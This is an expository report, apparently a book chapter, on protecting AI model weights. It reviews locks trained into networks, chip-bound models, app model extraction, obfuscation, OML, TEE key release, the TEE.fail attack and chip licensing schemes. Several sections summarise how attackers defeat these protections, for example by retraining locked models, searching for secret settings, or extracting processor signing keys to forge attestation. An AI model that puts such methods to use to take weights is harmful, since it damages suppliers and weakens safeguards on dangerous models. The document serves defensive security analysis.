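An owner can also train a model to work only when a secret signal is present. Ren, Wu and colleagues describe one version, M-LOCK, in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021). They first considered using one network trained to answer correctly, one trained to answer wrongly, and a third to choose between them. They rejected this design because a thief could keep the first network and delete the others.

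Instead they trained a single network on two sets of pictures. Pictures in one set had a secret pattern in the corner, such as a few bright pixels, and correct labels. Pictures in the other set had no pattern and wrong labels. The network learned to answer correctly only when the pattern was there.

EdgePro, a scheme Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts the signal inside the network. A neural network has layers of neurons, which each compute a number and pass it on. EdgePro picks 5% of the neurons in each layer at random and fixes their outputs at secret values. It also multiplies each layer's outputs by a secret factor. The network learns to answer correctly with these settings and wrongly without them, so the owner needs to encrypt only the settings, not the whole model.

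| Lock and task | Original model | With the signal | Without it | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-LOCK, 10 kinds of picture | 89.8% | 89.5% | 10.2% | 10% |
| M-LOCK, 100 kinds | 69.0% | 68.3% | 1.0% | 1% |
| M-LOCK, traffic signs, random wrong labels | 98.2% | 96.3% | 49.4% | About 2% |
| EdgePro, 10 kinds | 87.3% | 87.1% | 11.7% | 10% |
| EdgePro, 100 kinds | 73.8% | 70.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
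| EdgePro, 200 kinds | 55.5% | 55.1% | 0.35% | 0.5% |

This version of M-LOCK failed badly on traffic signs, where the model was still right half the time without the pattern. Ren and colleagues also tried a version in which each wrong label was the next category in the list. Without the pattern, that model scored 0.1% on handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%. A score that low is a flaw, because answers that are always wrong in the same way reveal the right one.

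EdgePro reduced accuracy for authorized users by an average of 0.7 percentage points across twelve models. Chen and colleagues report an average slowdown of 36.5%, although their timings for four models show slowdowns ranging from 18% to 113%.

M-LOCK assumes an attacker who has the model but has never seen the pattern. A single authorized picture would reveal the pattern, and the attacker could then add it to any other picture. Chen and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, who knows how EdgePro works and can read the device's memory at any time. They concede that anyone who learns the secret settings can use the model normally. The device has to use those settings in every authorized run, so the attacker they describe could read them then.

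Ren and colleagues' experiments don't show whether retraining would remove their lock. Chen and colleagues tested retraining against EdgePro, using 10% of the test data, and found that unauthorized accuracy stayed too low to be useful. Deleting the less important neurons raised it to as much as 62% on handwritten digits, but never above 8% on the tasks with 100 and 200 categories. The researchers also used a program to search for the secret settings. It found them in less than half an hour when the lock used one neuron. When the lock used two, the search took more than 13 hours in the easier of two tests and ran out of time in the harder one.

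These attackers had little data and computing power. An attacker with more of both might do better, because a lock made by training leaves the model's abilities in the weights, whereas good encryption leaves nothing usable. If retraining a locked copy of GPT-4 cost 1% of the $78 million that the model reportedly cost to train, the thief would pay $780,000, which is within the budget of RAND's OC3 class.

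### Tying a model to a chip

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, make the chip itself serve as the key. They write *P(m, h)* for the performance of a model *m* on hardware *h*, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means random guessing. *T(m, h)* is the time the model takes to run. Let *L(m)* be the locked model, *a* any authorized chip and *u* any unauthorized one. Every lock should leave authorized use almost unchanged:

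*P(L(m), a) ≈ P(m, a)* and *T(L(m), a) ≈ T(m, a)*

A soft lock makes the model much worse or much slower on other chips:

*P(L(m), u) ≪ P(m, u)* or *T(L(m), u) ≫ T(m, u)*

A hard lock leaves it no better than guessing there:

*P(L(m), u) ≈ 0*

Soft locks exploit differences in which number formats chips handle quickly and whether they can save time by skipping zeros. Clifford and colleagues retrained models so that converting them to a different format, or setting their smallest weights to zero, would sharply reduce their accuracy. An image classifier with 100 categories fell from 78% accuracy to about 1% when they zeroed a quarter of its weights. A version of the language model BERT that judged whether film reviews were positive fell from 92% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Some combinations failed. When they tried to lock a model to one 8-bit format and keep it from working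 in another, its accuracy in the authorized format dropped by about 40 percentage points and the lock had almost no effect.

A thief can avoid the loss of accuracy by making their chip imitate the authorized one in software, but this slows the model down. Clifford and colleagues measured the slowdown on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Imitating a chip that skips zeros cut its speed at reading text from 4,692 tokens per second to 2,468, and imitating an 8-bit chip cut it from 3,505 to 1,865. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, someone with a soft-locked model would still pay less than one cent per thousand tokens. That expense might make a pirate's business unprofitable, but it would hardly deter a group that wants a few thousand answers.

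Retraining restored most of the accuracy of image classifiers with a lock that took effect at 50% zeros, after about five passes through the training data. Classifiers with locks that took effect at 5% or 25% did not fully recover. In some cases, just adding random noise to the weights restored much of the performance. Clifford and colleagues estimate that removing a soft lock can cost about as much as adapting the model to its task did in the first place, if the thief has suitable data.

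Their hard locks work more like Deep-Lock. The software derives a fingerprint from the chip's physical behavior and uses it to scramble the parameters, which the authorized chip unscrambles when it loads the model. An image classifier scored 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10%, no better than random guessing, with any other. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time and did not increase the time per answer.

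How much a hard lock protects depends on the fingerprint. One type counts the clock cycles a chip needs for a series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Trying them all on the small test model would take one processor at most 33 days, so a hundred processors could finish in eight hours. A large model would take longer, since the attacker might have to run it to check each guess. But he may not have to guess, because chips of the same model gave the same fingerprint, and he could buy a matching chip.

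A better fingerprint comes from the random pattern that appears in a chip's memory when it is switched on. It provides more than 256 bits, too many to guess, and can be unique to one chip. In a 2025 poster on the same work, Clifford and colleagues note that this requires support that the chip's built-in software does not yet provide.

Clifford and colleagues assume an attacker who has the locked weights and the architecture but no authorized chip, such as a thief who has copied the file. This assumption excludes the licensed customer, who has the chip, can run the model whenever he likes, and has the unscrambled weights on his machine each time he does. They acknowledge that none of the locks provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them.

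A related scheme, DeepAttest, protects the device instead of the model. *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (Chen, Fu and colleagues) describes a device that runs a model only if the model's weights contain a hidden mark. The check runs inside a TEE and slowed two image models by only 0.7% and 1.9%. A device maker could use it to control what customers run on its products. But a stolen model would still run on any device without the check, so the scheme would stop a thief only if every suitable chip had one.

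### What happened to locked models in phone apps

For years, app developers have put encrypted models on devices that their customers control. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone, mostly for tasks such as recognizing faces and reading bank cards. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models. Sun and colleagues still obtained working models from 66% of the apps that did.

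They describe their attack as unsophisticated and their results as a lower bound. Some developers had encrypted a model several times, or encrypted both the model and the code that used it, but the attack still extracted the model. Some suppliers' software checked the app's license before releasing the decryption key. That check succeeds on a paying customer's phone, which leaves the decrypted model in the memory of a device the supplier doesn't control.

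An extracted model was often used in many apps, because app developers buy models from the same few suppliers. Eighteen of the extracted models were used in 347 apps. Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases of different companies using the same license, including one shared by 12 companies, which suggests that some of the companies had not paid.

The apps are from about 2020, and their models were small enough to fit on a phone, so the rates are weak evidence of how a leading AI company would protect its most valuable product. Still, most of these suppliers were protecting commercial products, and encryption gave them little protection once the customer had the key. Phone makers offer TEEs, but 54% of the apps with models ran faster by using the phone's graphics processor, which TEEs could not easily use.

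### Can code hide a key that it uses?

If the customer's machine has no protected hardware, the supplier can only try to hide the decryption key through obfuscation. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method of obfuscation can hide the secrets of every program.

"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" sets a demanding standard called a virtual black box. Someone who holds the obfuscated code should learn nothing that he couldn't learn by giving the program inputs and looking at its outputs. The paper then constructs programs that no obfuscation can protect to this standard. Roughly speaking, such a program reveals a secret when its input is a working copy of itself. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can supply that input. Someone who can only give the program inputs and see its outputs has no copy to supply and can hardly do better than guess the secret.

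The proof rules out a universal obfuscator, but its counterexamples are artificial, so it may still be possible to obfuscate particular useful programs. The proof also doesn't rule out weaker goals such as indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a method for this whose security rests on well-studied mathematical assumptions.

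Even a perfectly hidden key would not protect the model if the customer could copy the decrypted weights from memory. The obfuscation has to cover the whole computation from question to answer, including the model's billions of parameters, not just the small program that decrypts them.

Hiding a key even in a small program has proved hard. In the WhibOx contests, programmers publish code that contains a hidden key, and anyone else can try to find it. According to WhibOx (2019), companies wanted such code for DRM and mobile payments but relied on their own secret designs because sound public ones were so hard to make.

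In the 2017 contest, attackers recovered the keys from all 94 entries. Only 13 lasted more than a day, and the winner lasted about four weeks. WhibOx (2019) lists three entries as unbroken at the close of the second contest, but researchers broke the three winning entries the following year. In 2021 the organizers switched from encryption to digital signatures, and none of the 97 entries lasted more than 35 hours. The next contest also used signatures, and WhibOx (2024) credits its most successful attackers, a team mainly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, with 46 breaks.

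The contests probably make hidden keys look somewhat weaker than they are in commercial products. The organizers limited the size and running time of the 2019 programs, and every attacker knew what to look for. A company can surround the key with far more code and change it with each update, and Denuvo's obfuscation held for years on some games. But the attackers also had little to gain, since in 2024 they and the designers competed for $2,000 in total. A leading model would attract people with far more money and time.

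### OML and the attempt to keep control of a downloaded model

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to let anyone download a model while its owner controls each use. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. To ask a question *x*, a user first computes *h(x)*, a short code that identifies the question. The owner combines this code with a secret key *k* and returns a permission *σ(h(x), k)*, which is valid only for that question. The model runs on the user's computer and should give a good answer only if it receives the question and the matching permission.

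If the code *h(x)* hides the question, the user's data stays private, but the owner can't tell a harmless question from a request for help with a weapon. The owner can then control only who asks and how often. If the code reveals the question, the user loses that privacy, which is one of the main benefits of a local copy.

Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who can inspect and change everything in the downloaded model and can also buy a limited number of permissions. Since he could delete a plain check in front of the model, the check has to be so deeply mixed into the model's computation that removing it would destroy the model. They describe several ways to attempt this:

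| Construction | What it relies on | Effect on speed | After an authorized run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obfuscation | Software | Almost none | A skilled attacker may recover the working model |
| TEE | Hardware | Moderate slowdown | The weights stay hidden if the TEE holds |
| Computing on encrypted data | Cryptography | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | The weights stay encrypted |
| A mixture | All three | Depends on the size of the strongly protected part | Only that part stays well protected |
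| Fingerprints (OML 1.0) | Detection and fines | Almost none | The user had working weights from the start |

Fully homomorphic encryption, which means computing on encrypted data, is the only one of these methods that protects the weights during an authorized run without requiring the model's owner to trust the customer's hardware. The customer's computer never decrypts the weights, and it produces an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt. At the slowdowns Cheng and colleagues give, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and twelve days. The owner could also read every answer, which a hospital would be unlikely to accept.

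TEEs are more practical than Cheng and colleagues suggest. Clifford and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 and H200 among the chips with a TEE, whereas Cheng and colleagues wrote that suitable GPUs, the chips that run large models, were not yet commercially available.

Cheng and colleagues also state three theorems about what any such scheme can achieve. No scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions. If indistinguishability obfuscation works for a given class of models, a secure scheme exists for that class. The last theorem says that an owner has to ration answers even if the lock is perfect, because an attacker can train his own model on them. The safe number of answers is at most about

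*c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²*

Here *d* measures the complexity of the model, *ε* is the error the attacker will tolerate, *δ* is the chance that the attack fails, and *c* is a constant. An attacker who accepts twice the error needs about a quarter as many answers. The theorem applies to a simplified setting with random questions, so it doesn't give a usable limit for a real language model.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready for use, detects unreported use instead of locking the model. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions. Companies that offer the model to the public have to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors send them the secret questions. If a company's service gives a secret response and the company has no matching record, it loses money. If a company fails to report a share *α* of its uses, *n* independent tests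 catch it with probability *1 − (1 − α)ⁿ*. If it hides 5% of its uses, 100 tests have a 99.4% chance of catching it.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a language model with about 7 billion parameters, the largest in any of these experiments. It could learn roughly 1,000 secret pairs with almost no loss of ability. When they trained it further on ordinary data, as a customer might, it retained at least half of the pairs if it had learned no more than 2,000. That may be enough to catch a dishonest company, but a group that runs the model privately on its own computers will never receive a test question.

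## Releasing the decryption key only to verified hardware

A licensed customer can get around most locks on model weights because his own machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could let the machine do this without letting him read the result. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks all other software from reading it, including the operating system, which can normally read any program's memory. A supplier can then send the decryption key to the customer's machine and keep it secret from the customer, as long as the hardware's protections aren't broken.

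### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example licenses a closed model, meaning one whose developer does not publish the weights. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how such a model can run on the customer's own computers. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights. It also prepares and signs the software that will run them, and records the software's measurement, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a single byte changes the fingerprint.
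2. The hospital's technicians start this software in a TEE on approved hardware, and the processor measures it as it loads.
3. A program called the verifier sends the TEE a new random number. The TEE answers with a signed report containing that number, the measurement, and the state of the processor and the GPUs.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the report with the values that the supplier has approved.
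5. If everything matches, a key service confirms who is asking and sends the decryption key to the TEE over an encrypted channel.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting questions.

The random number keeps the hospital from reusing an old report that passed. The verifier also rejects machines with unexpected firmware (the software built into the hardware), disabled security features or revoked certificates.

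The model's decryption key travels over the hospital's own network, so it needs protection in transit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the signed report includes a temporary public key that the TEE has just generated. The key service encrypts the decryption key with this public key, and only the TEE can decrypt it.

The Xbox One's startup chain stopped the console when it found changed software. Here the hospital can start any software, but changed software has a different measurement, so it never receives the key.

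The supplier does not need to hide anything in the software itself. Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company, recommend that everyone involved be able to read its source code. The hospital can then check that the program does not pass on patients' data, and the supplier can check that it does not write the decrypted weights to a disk. Anthropic and Pattern Labs also recommend a build process that always produces the same file from the same source code. Otherwise, whoever builds the program could add something that the others would not see.

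Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have their own TEEs, which exchange encrypted data with the processor's TEE. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), eight Hopper GPUs working together send one another unencrypted data, while the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic too. The GPU's protection still depends on the processor's TEE, which, according to Intel, establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flow between them.

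### Ending a license, with and without a network link

A license in this design is a rule in the key service, and the supplier ends the license by changing the rule. In one test in Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the supplier disables a model's key, and decryption must then fail when the machine or the service starts. The TEE also gets no key if the data for checking its signed report have expired, or if the key server is down. A broken key server can therefore leave a hospital with a valid license without its model, just as an expired license would.

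These refusals take effect at startup. A copy that is already running when the license ends has the decrypted weights in memory and could keep working until someone restarts it. A supplier can write a firm deadline into the software, for example by making it check for permission every day and erase the weights if none arrives. The customer could remove that instruction on an ordinary computer, but in a TEE, removing it would change the measurement, and the changed program would not receive the key.

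For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This gives an attacker who has found a way to deceive the service few chances to try it. They also want the supplier to log every use of the key.

Some customers will not allow any outside connection, so the key service has to run on their premises, as it does in Nvidia's design. The supplier loads the key and the release rules into a server there, and Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows the verifier to take its reference data from a local store while the network blocks general internet access. The six steps stay the same, but the supplier can no longer quickly withdraw permission, because notice of a canceled license or an unsafe type of processor reaches the server only when someone brings it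 in.

So permission has to expire unless the supplier renews it. Suppose the hospital's server accepts revocation data up to 30 days old. If the supplier discovers that a processor is unsafe just after delivering an update, the server may keep releasing keys to it for almost 30 days. A seven-day limit would shorten that period, but the hospital would need 52 deliveries a year and could lose access to the model if it missed one. The server also needs a clock that the customer can't set back, because it can't check the date with an outside source.

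Where the supplier puts the key service also affects who could steal the key.

| Location of the key service | Works without an outside link | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's account at a cloud company | No | The cloud company, or someone who takes over the account |
| Supplier's own machine | No | Mistakes in a service that the supplier has to build itself |
| Customer's premises | Yes | The customer, if only software protects the key |
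| Inside the TEE | Yes, if the TEE can keep the key between restarts | A break of the TEE |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if another party hosts the key service and only software rules protect it, that party can technically decrypt the weights. This is a serious problem for a server in the customer's building. Nvidia's documents allow for a hardware security module, a device made to hold keys and resist tampering, which is a much better place for the key. The customer still needs to defeat only the module or the TEE, whichever is easier.

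### Promises about weights and promises about data

On the same machine, the supplier wants to hide the weights from the customer, and the customer wants to hide its questions and the model's answers from the supplier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent goals, meaning that a system can achieve either one without the other.

Nvidia publishes a reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, that suppliers and customers can adapt to run proprietary models on customers' machines. In its introduction, Nvidia promises that the supplier "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code" on the customer's premises. The customer decides what data go in, where the answers go and what the system records. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, whoever operates the machines can start and stop the service but can't read the weights or the keys. In a separate article,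 Nvidia calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model suppliers, so it clearly intends the design to protect the weights even from a dishonest customer.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer design principles rather than a product. They include delivering a model to a customer's premises among the uses of a TEE that hides the weights, but they are more cautious than Nvidia about what it can achieve. They list physical attacks as a risk and note that for its two highest security levels, RAND calls for TEEs protected against such attacks and for keys that never leave the TEE. For models that need those levels, they suggest that even the developer might give up direct access to the unencrypted weights.

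Google already delivers its closed Gemini models to customers' buildings. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes an isolated version, which has no outside connection and runs on hardware Google supplies, and a connected version, which runs on the customer's own hardware with software Google manages. In April 2026, Google began previewing its latest Gemini Flash models on the connected version, having already offered them on the isolated one. The announcement promises customers "total control" over their data but promises nothing about the security of the model weights. This is natural, since customers have no reason to care whether Google's weights are safe. Google may protect the weights well, but outsiders can't judge that from the announcement.

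| Design | Weights | Customer's data | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | The supplier keeps exclusive control | The supplier does not see questions or answers | Customer's |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Only approved software in a TEE can read them | A separate goal, which the system can also meet | A cloud company's or customer's |
| Sambi, for Google | No promise | The customer keeps total control | Google's or customer's |

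On the customer's premises, the promise about data is much easier to keep. The hospital is guarding its own data in its own building, and the supplier would have to smuggle the data out through software that the hospital can inspect and a network that it controls. The weights are harder to protect because the hospital, which guards the building, might want to steal them.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company published an attack called TEE.fail. It required physical access to a server, privileged control of its software, and equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, according to *TEE.fail*, a summary of the work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026). They believe hobbyists could carry out the attack with secondhand parts.

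The team extracted signing keys from Intel processors that had every available update and that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that an approved processor is running approved software. The verifier in step 4 would find a valid signature and the expected values, so the key service would work as designed and send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

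Chuang and colleagues demonstrated nearly all of this, but did not steal a proprietary model's weights. They passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running programs, including a service for a language model, outside any TEE. They could also present a signed GPU report from a different computer as their own. A supplier whose key service relied on the same signed reports would have seen no sign of the attack. They did not need to break the GPU, because trust in the GPU depended on the processor.

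Keeping the key inside the TEE would not have solved the problem either. The team extracted a blockchain network's master key, shared by all the machines running the network, directly from one machine's TEE. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a TEE on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though AMD had added a feature to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

Two physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, defeated Intel's protection on older servers with DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Shortly afterward, the TEE.fail attack extended this to newer servers with DDR5 memory, which suppliers would want for large models.

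The $1,000 excludes the server, which a licensed customer already has, and the skill and time that went into developing the attack. Even so, it is very low, at most $400 more than the minimum cost that Microsoft set for an attack on the Xbox One, where the security protected only games.

One extracted key can also help people who have never touched the broken processor, because they can use it to sign false reports for any machine. Verifiers will reject the key once Intel revokes it, but Intel has to learn of the theft first, and the thief can keep it secret.

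### A threat model made for the cloud

Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

This is a reasonable position for a cloud data center. A company that rents out thousands of servers controls who enters the building, and it would lose its business if customers caught it stealing from them. The TEE protects customers against network intruders and much of what the company's own administrators could do through software, while locks and guards protect against physical attacks.

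A customer who wants to break his license owns the server, so he controls who enters the room and can work on the machine for months without a guard stopping him. Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their hardware is meant to resist, but these are the attacks he is best placed to carry out. The chipmakers are honest about this limit, but it effectively means that the protection does not apply when a supplier sends weights to such a customer.

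Wombatech (2025) relays a warning from the security expert HD Moore that organizations running TEEs on their own premises may not know that physical attacks are out of scope. For a licensed model, the supplier needs this warning most.

The chipmakers' position is also narrower than the industry's stated aim. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware and software companies, wants to make access to a TEE unprofitable or impractical even for the platform's owner, according to a definition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. A TEE that can be broken with $1,000 of equipment falls far short of that aim if it protects a leading model.

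Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" in scope, such as devices that tap the connections to memory, and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. But they leave it to the processor's maker to protect the processor's memory, and Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such devices. A supplier who read only Nvidia's document could easily believe it was protected against these devices when nobody was providing that protection.

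The same document explains that Nvidia's link to the GPU encrypts the same message differently each time, because repeated patterns could reveal something about the data to an attacker. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption lacks this variation, which Chuang and colleagues identify as a fundamental weakness. Intel's older design for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server design handles up to a terabyte, which is far more useful for running AI models, but it is also easier to attack.

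Software attacks are also a concern. In 2026 researchers disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's TEE that needs only software. Tom's Hardware reported that whoever runs the host machine could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack requires control of startup firmware, which an on-premises customer has. AMD's threat model explicitly treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD had set out to prevent this kind of attack.

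Releasing the key only to verified hardware would still stop many people. With encrypted weights and a TEE, the employee who leaked Mistral's model would have needed to take apart hardware in the server room or find someone who could. So would a thief who copied the hospital's disks over the network, or a customer who just wanted to keep using the model after the license ended. The design is weakest against a determined customer with a few skilled people, which is the kind of customer the supplier of a dangerous model should worry about most.

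### Guarded sites, supplier-run machines and later chips

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update. The researchers expect attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Suppliers therefore have to control where the machines are or wait for new hardware.

After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking that a processor is in a secure cloud data center before trusting it. A stricter version accepts only listed processors at sites known to be secure. An AI supplier could do the same. A list would help against a thief who has an encrypted copy of the model and breaks the TEE of a server he bought, since his processor isn't on the list. But if the list includes processors in the customer's own building, it doesn't protect against a customer who breaks the TEE of one of them.

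The list works against him only if the machines are somewhere he can't open them. For example, a hospital could rent servers in a data center run by a third company that lets neither the hospital nor the supplier touch the hardware alone. The TEE would hide the hospital's data from that company, and the company's guards would protect the supplier's weights. Many hospitals could accept this, but a military customer or a factory that wants everything on its own premises probably could not.

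The supplier can also provide the machine. Google does so for customers of its isolated version, and Nvidia describes deployments in which AI companies operate dedicated hosts. The supplier can then choose hardware that resists tampering, seal it, inspect it and take it back when the license ends.

Seals and inspections mostly detect tampering after it has happened. If the supplier inspects the machine every month, a customer who opens it the day after a visit has about four weeks before anyone notices. The supplier can then sue, but the customer will already have copied the weights. A machine that erases its keys when someone opens it would be better, but its designers would have to anticipate how a skilled attacker might get in, and the attacker could practice on other machines of the same type.

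Later processors may resist TEE.fail. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the security features of its EPYC 9006 series, the successor to the generation that TEE.fail broke. In July 2026, XPU.pub (2026) expected the main models to ship the following quarter. AMD's list does not name the attacks that the new features address, so it is too early to count on them against TEE.fail. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Rubin generation can protect a whole rack of GPUs at close to normal speed. That speed makes TEEs more practical for the largest models, but it does not fix the weakness that TEE.fail exposed.

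AMD did fix another physical attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security component. AMD considered this outside its threat model as well, but released fixes between November 2025 and April 2026, months before it made the flaw public in August. AMD seems willing to go beyond its threat model when an update is enough, whereas fixing TEE.fail would require a change to the chip.

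Fixes of this kind work unusually well with key release. A supplier of encrypted weights can set its verifier to reject any processor without the latest update, so a customer who refuses the update loses the model at the next restart. Owners of pirated copies of Windows XP, by contrast, could refuse Service Pack 1 and keep using their copies. The supplier also has to reject old versions of its own software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a retired version with a known flaw stays on the approved list, an attacker can run it again to get the weights.

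### What one extraction changes

All these measures help the supplier decide who gets the key next time, but they don't affect a customer who has already copied the decrypted weights. Like someone who downloaded the leaked LLaMA, that customer can run the model without a TEE, a signed report or a key.

Suppose a company buys a one-year license in January, extracts the weights over a weekend in March, and keeps using the licensed copy as before. The supplier's log shows a normal release of the key to an approved machine, because the theft happened after the release. When the license ends in December, the key service refuses the next request, but the company has already had readable weights for nine months. Even if the supplier blocks the company's processors, changes the key and requires new firmware from every other customer, the extracted copy will still work.

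If a key is stolen, encrypting the weights again with a new key protects the new file, but the stolen key still opens the old one. Encrypted copies can therefore remain a danger long after a license has ended. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attackers who steal encrypted weights and keep them until someone breaks into the key service or finds a weakness in the encryption. Waiting several years would hardly be worthwhile for a model that open-weight developers will match within months, but it could be for one with a rare and dangerous ability.

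This also makes a license attractive to people who want to steal the weights. An intelligence service could try to break into the developer's network, which is probably the best-defended place where the weights exist. Or it could set up a company, buy a license and receive an encrypted copy along with permission to decrypt it in its own building. A supplier can reduce this risk by vetting customers and selling local copies to only a few. Once a customer has readable weights, though, the only license check that could still stop unauthorized use is one built into the chips that applies to any model they run.

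## Chips that need a license to run

Several researchers have proposed putting the license check in AI chips, so that a chip would stop computing unless its owner kept getting new licenses for it. The check would work the same way whether the model's weights were paid for, stolen or downloaded from a public torrent.

### A license measured in clock cycles

Two American research organizations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed offline licensing in January 2024. That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) set out a minimal version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The aim was to keep groups without a regulator's approval from training dangerous models, and to make stolen or smuggled chips useless. The licensing is "offline" because the chip needs no constant network link, and its owner can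 request licenses by email and load them by hand.

A license is a small file that contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the identification number of the one chip it is for, and its own identification number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. Petrie's example license allows a quadrillion (10¹⁵) cycles, which a chip running at 1.6 billion cycles per second would use up in just over a week.

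The chip handles a license as follows:

1. When it starts, it verifies that the manufacturer signed its firmware, then looks for a license in its memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature and the chip's identification number. It also checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a plausible figure.
3. If everything is in order, it permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
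4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.
5. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses all computation until the owner supplies one.

An owner can load several licenses in advance so that the chip goes straight from one to the next. If the owner turns the chip off, the rest of the current allowance is lost, because saving it would require memory that the chip can update but the owner can't.

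In RAND's milder version, a chip with an expired license would fall to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). An answer that usually takes ten seconds would take about 17 minutes. That delay would ruin a business, but it might not stop a group willing to wait for answers to a few important questions.

Petrie rates two security features as most important. The chip has to reject firmware that the manufacturer didn't sign, as well as older signed versions without the license check. It also needs memory that its owner can't easily rewrite, to hold its identification number and a record of used licenses. Nvidia's public documents imply that its H100 chip has both, but don't show how much of that memory is free. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of this kind, and it can set each of them only once. If it has 100 and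 each license uses one, each license has to last at least 18 days to cover five years of constant use. A regulator who wanted to stop the chip in an emergency might then have to wait more than two weeks for the current license to expire.

An owner who had stockpiled ten one-week licenses could keep running a chip for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof from the chip that it has used its old licenses before they grant new ones.

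The firmware version is still vulnerable to physical attacks, such as someone tampering with the wires that feed the meter. Petrie's main counterargument is that such attacks could be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware would take three months and a sturdier version six. Two years later, Ansari rated 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and classed off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

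### One guarded module or thousands of small checks

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware and software were genuine and up to date. Where the rules required an operating license, the chip would also need a current one. As with key release, refusing a security update would lock the owner out, but here the owner would lose use of the whole chip.

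The more openly the owner is willing to cheat, the stronger the module has to be. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. If inspectors visit occasionally, it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks. An owner who lets no inspector in, such as someone running stolen weights in a rented warehouse, doesn't care about marks, so the chip has to resist tampering by itself.

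*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the license check into the chip itself. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread across the chip, and each does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. A block does its job only while it has an allowance, which is zero when the chip starts. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, the chip's owner sends that number to the licensing authority, and the block verifies the signed reply. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.

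If some blocks stop working, the chip's results are wrong. An attacker therefore has to bypass most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

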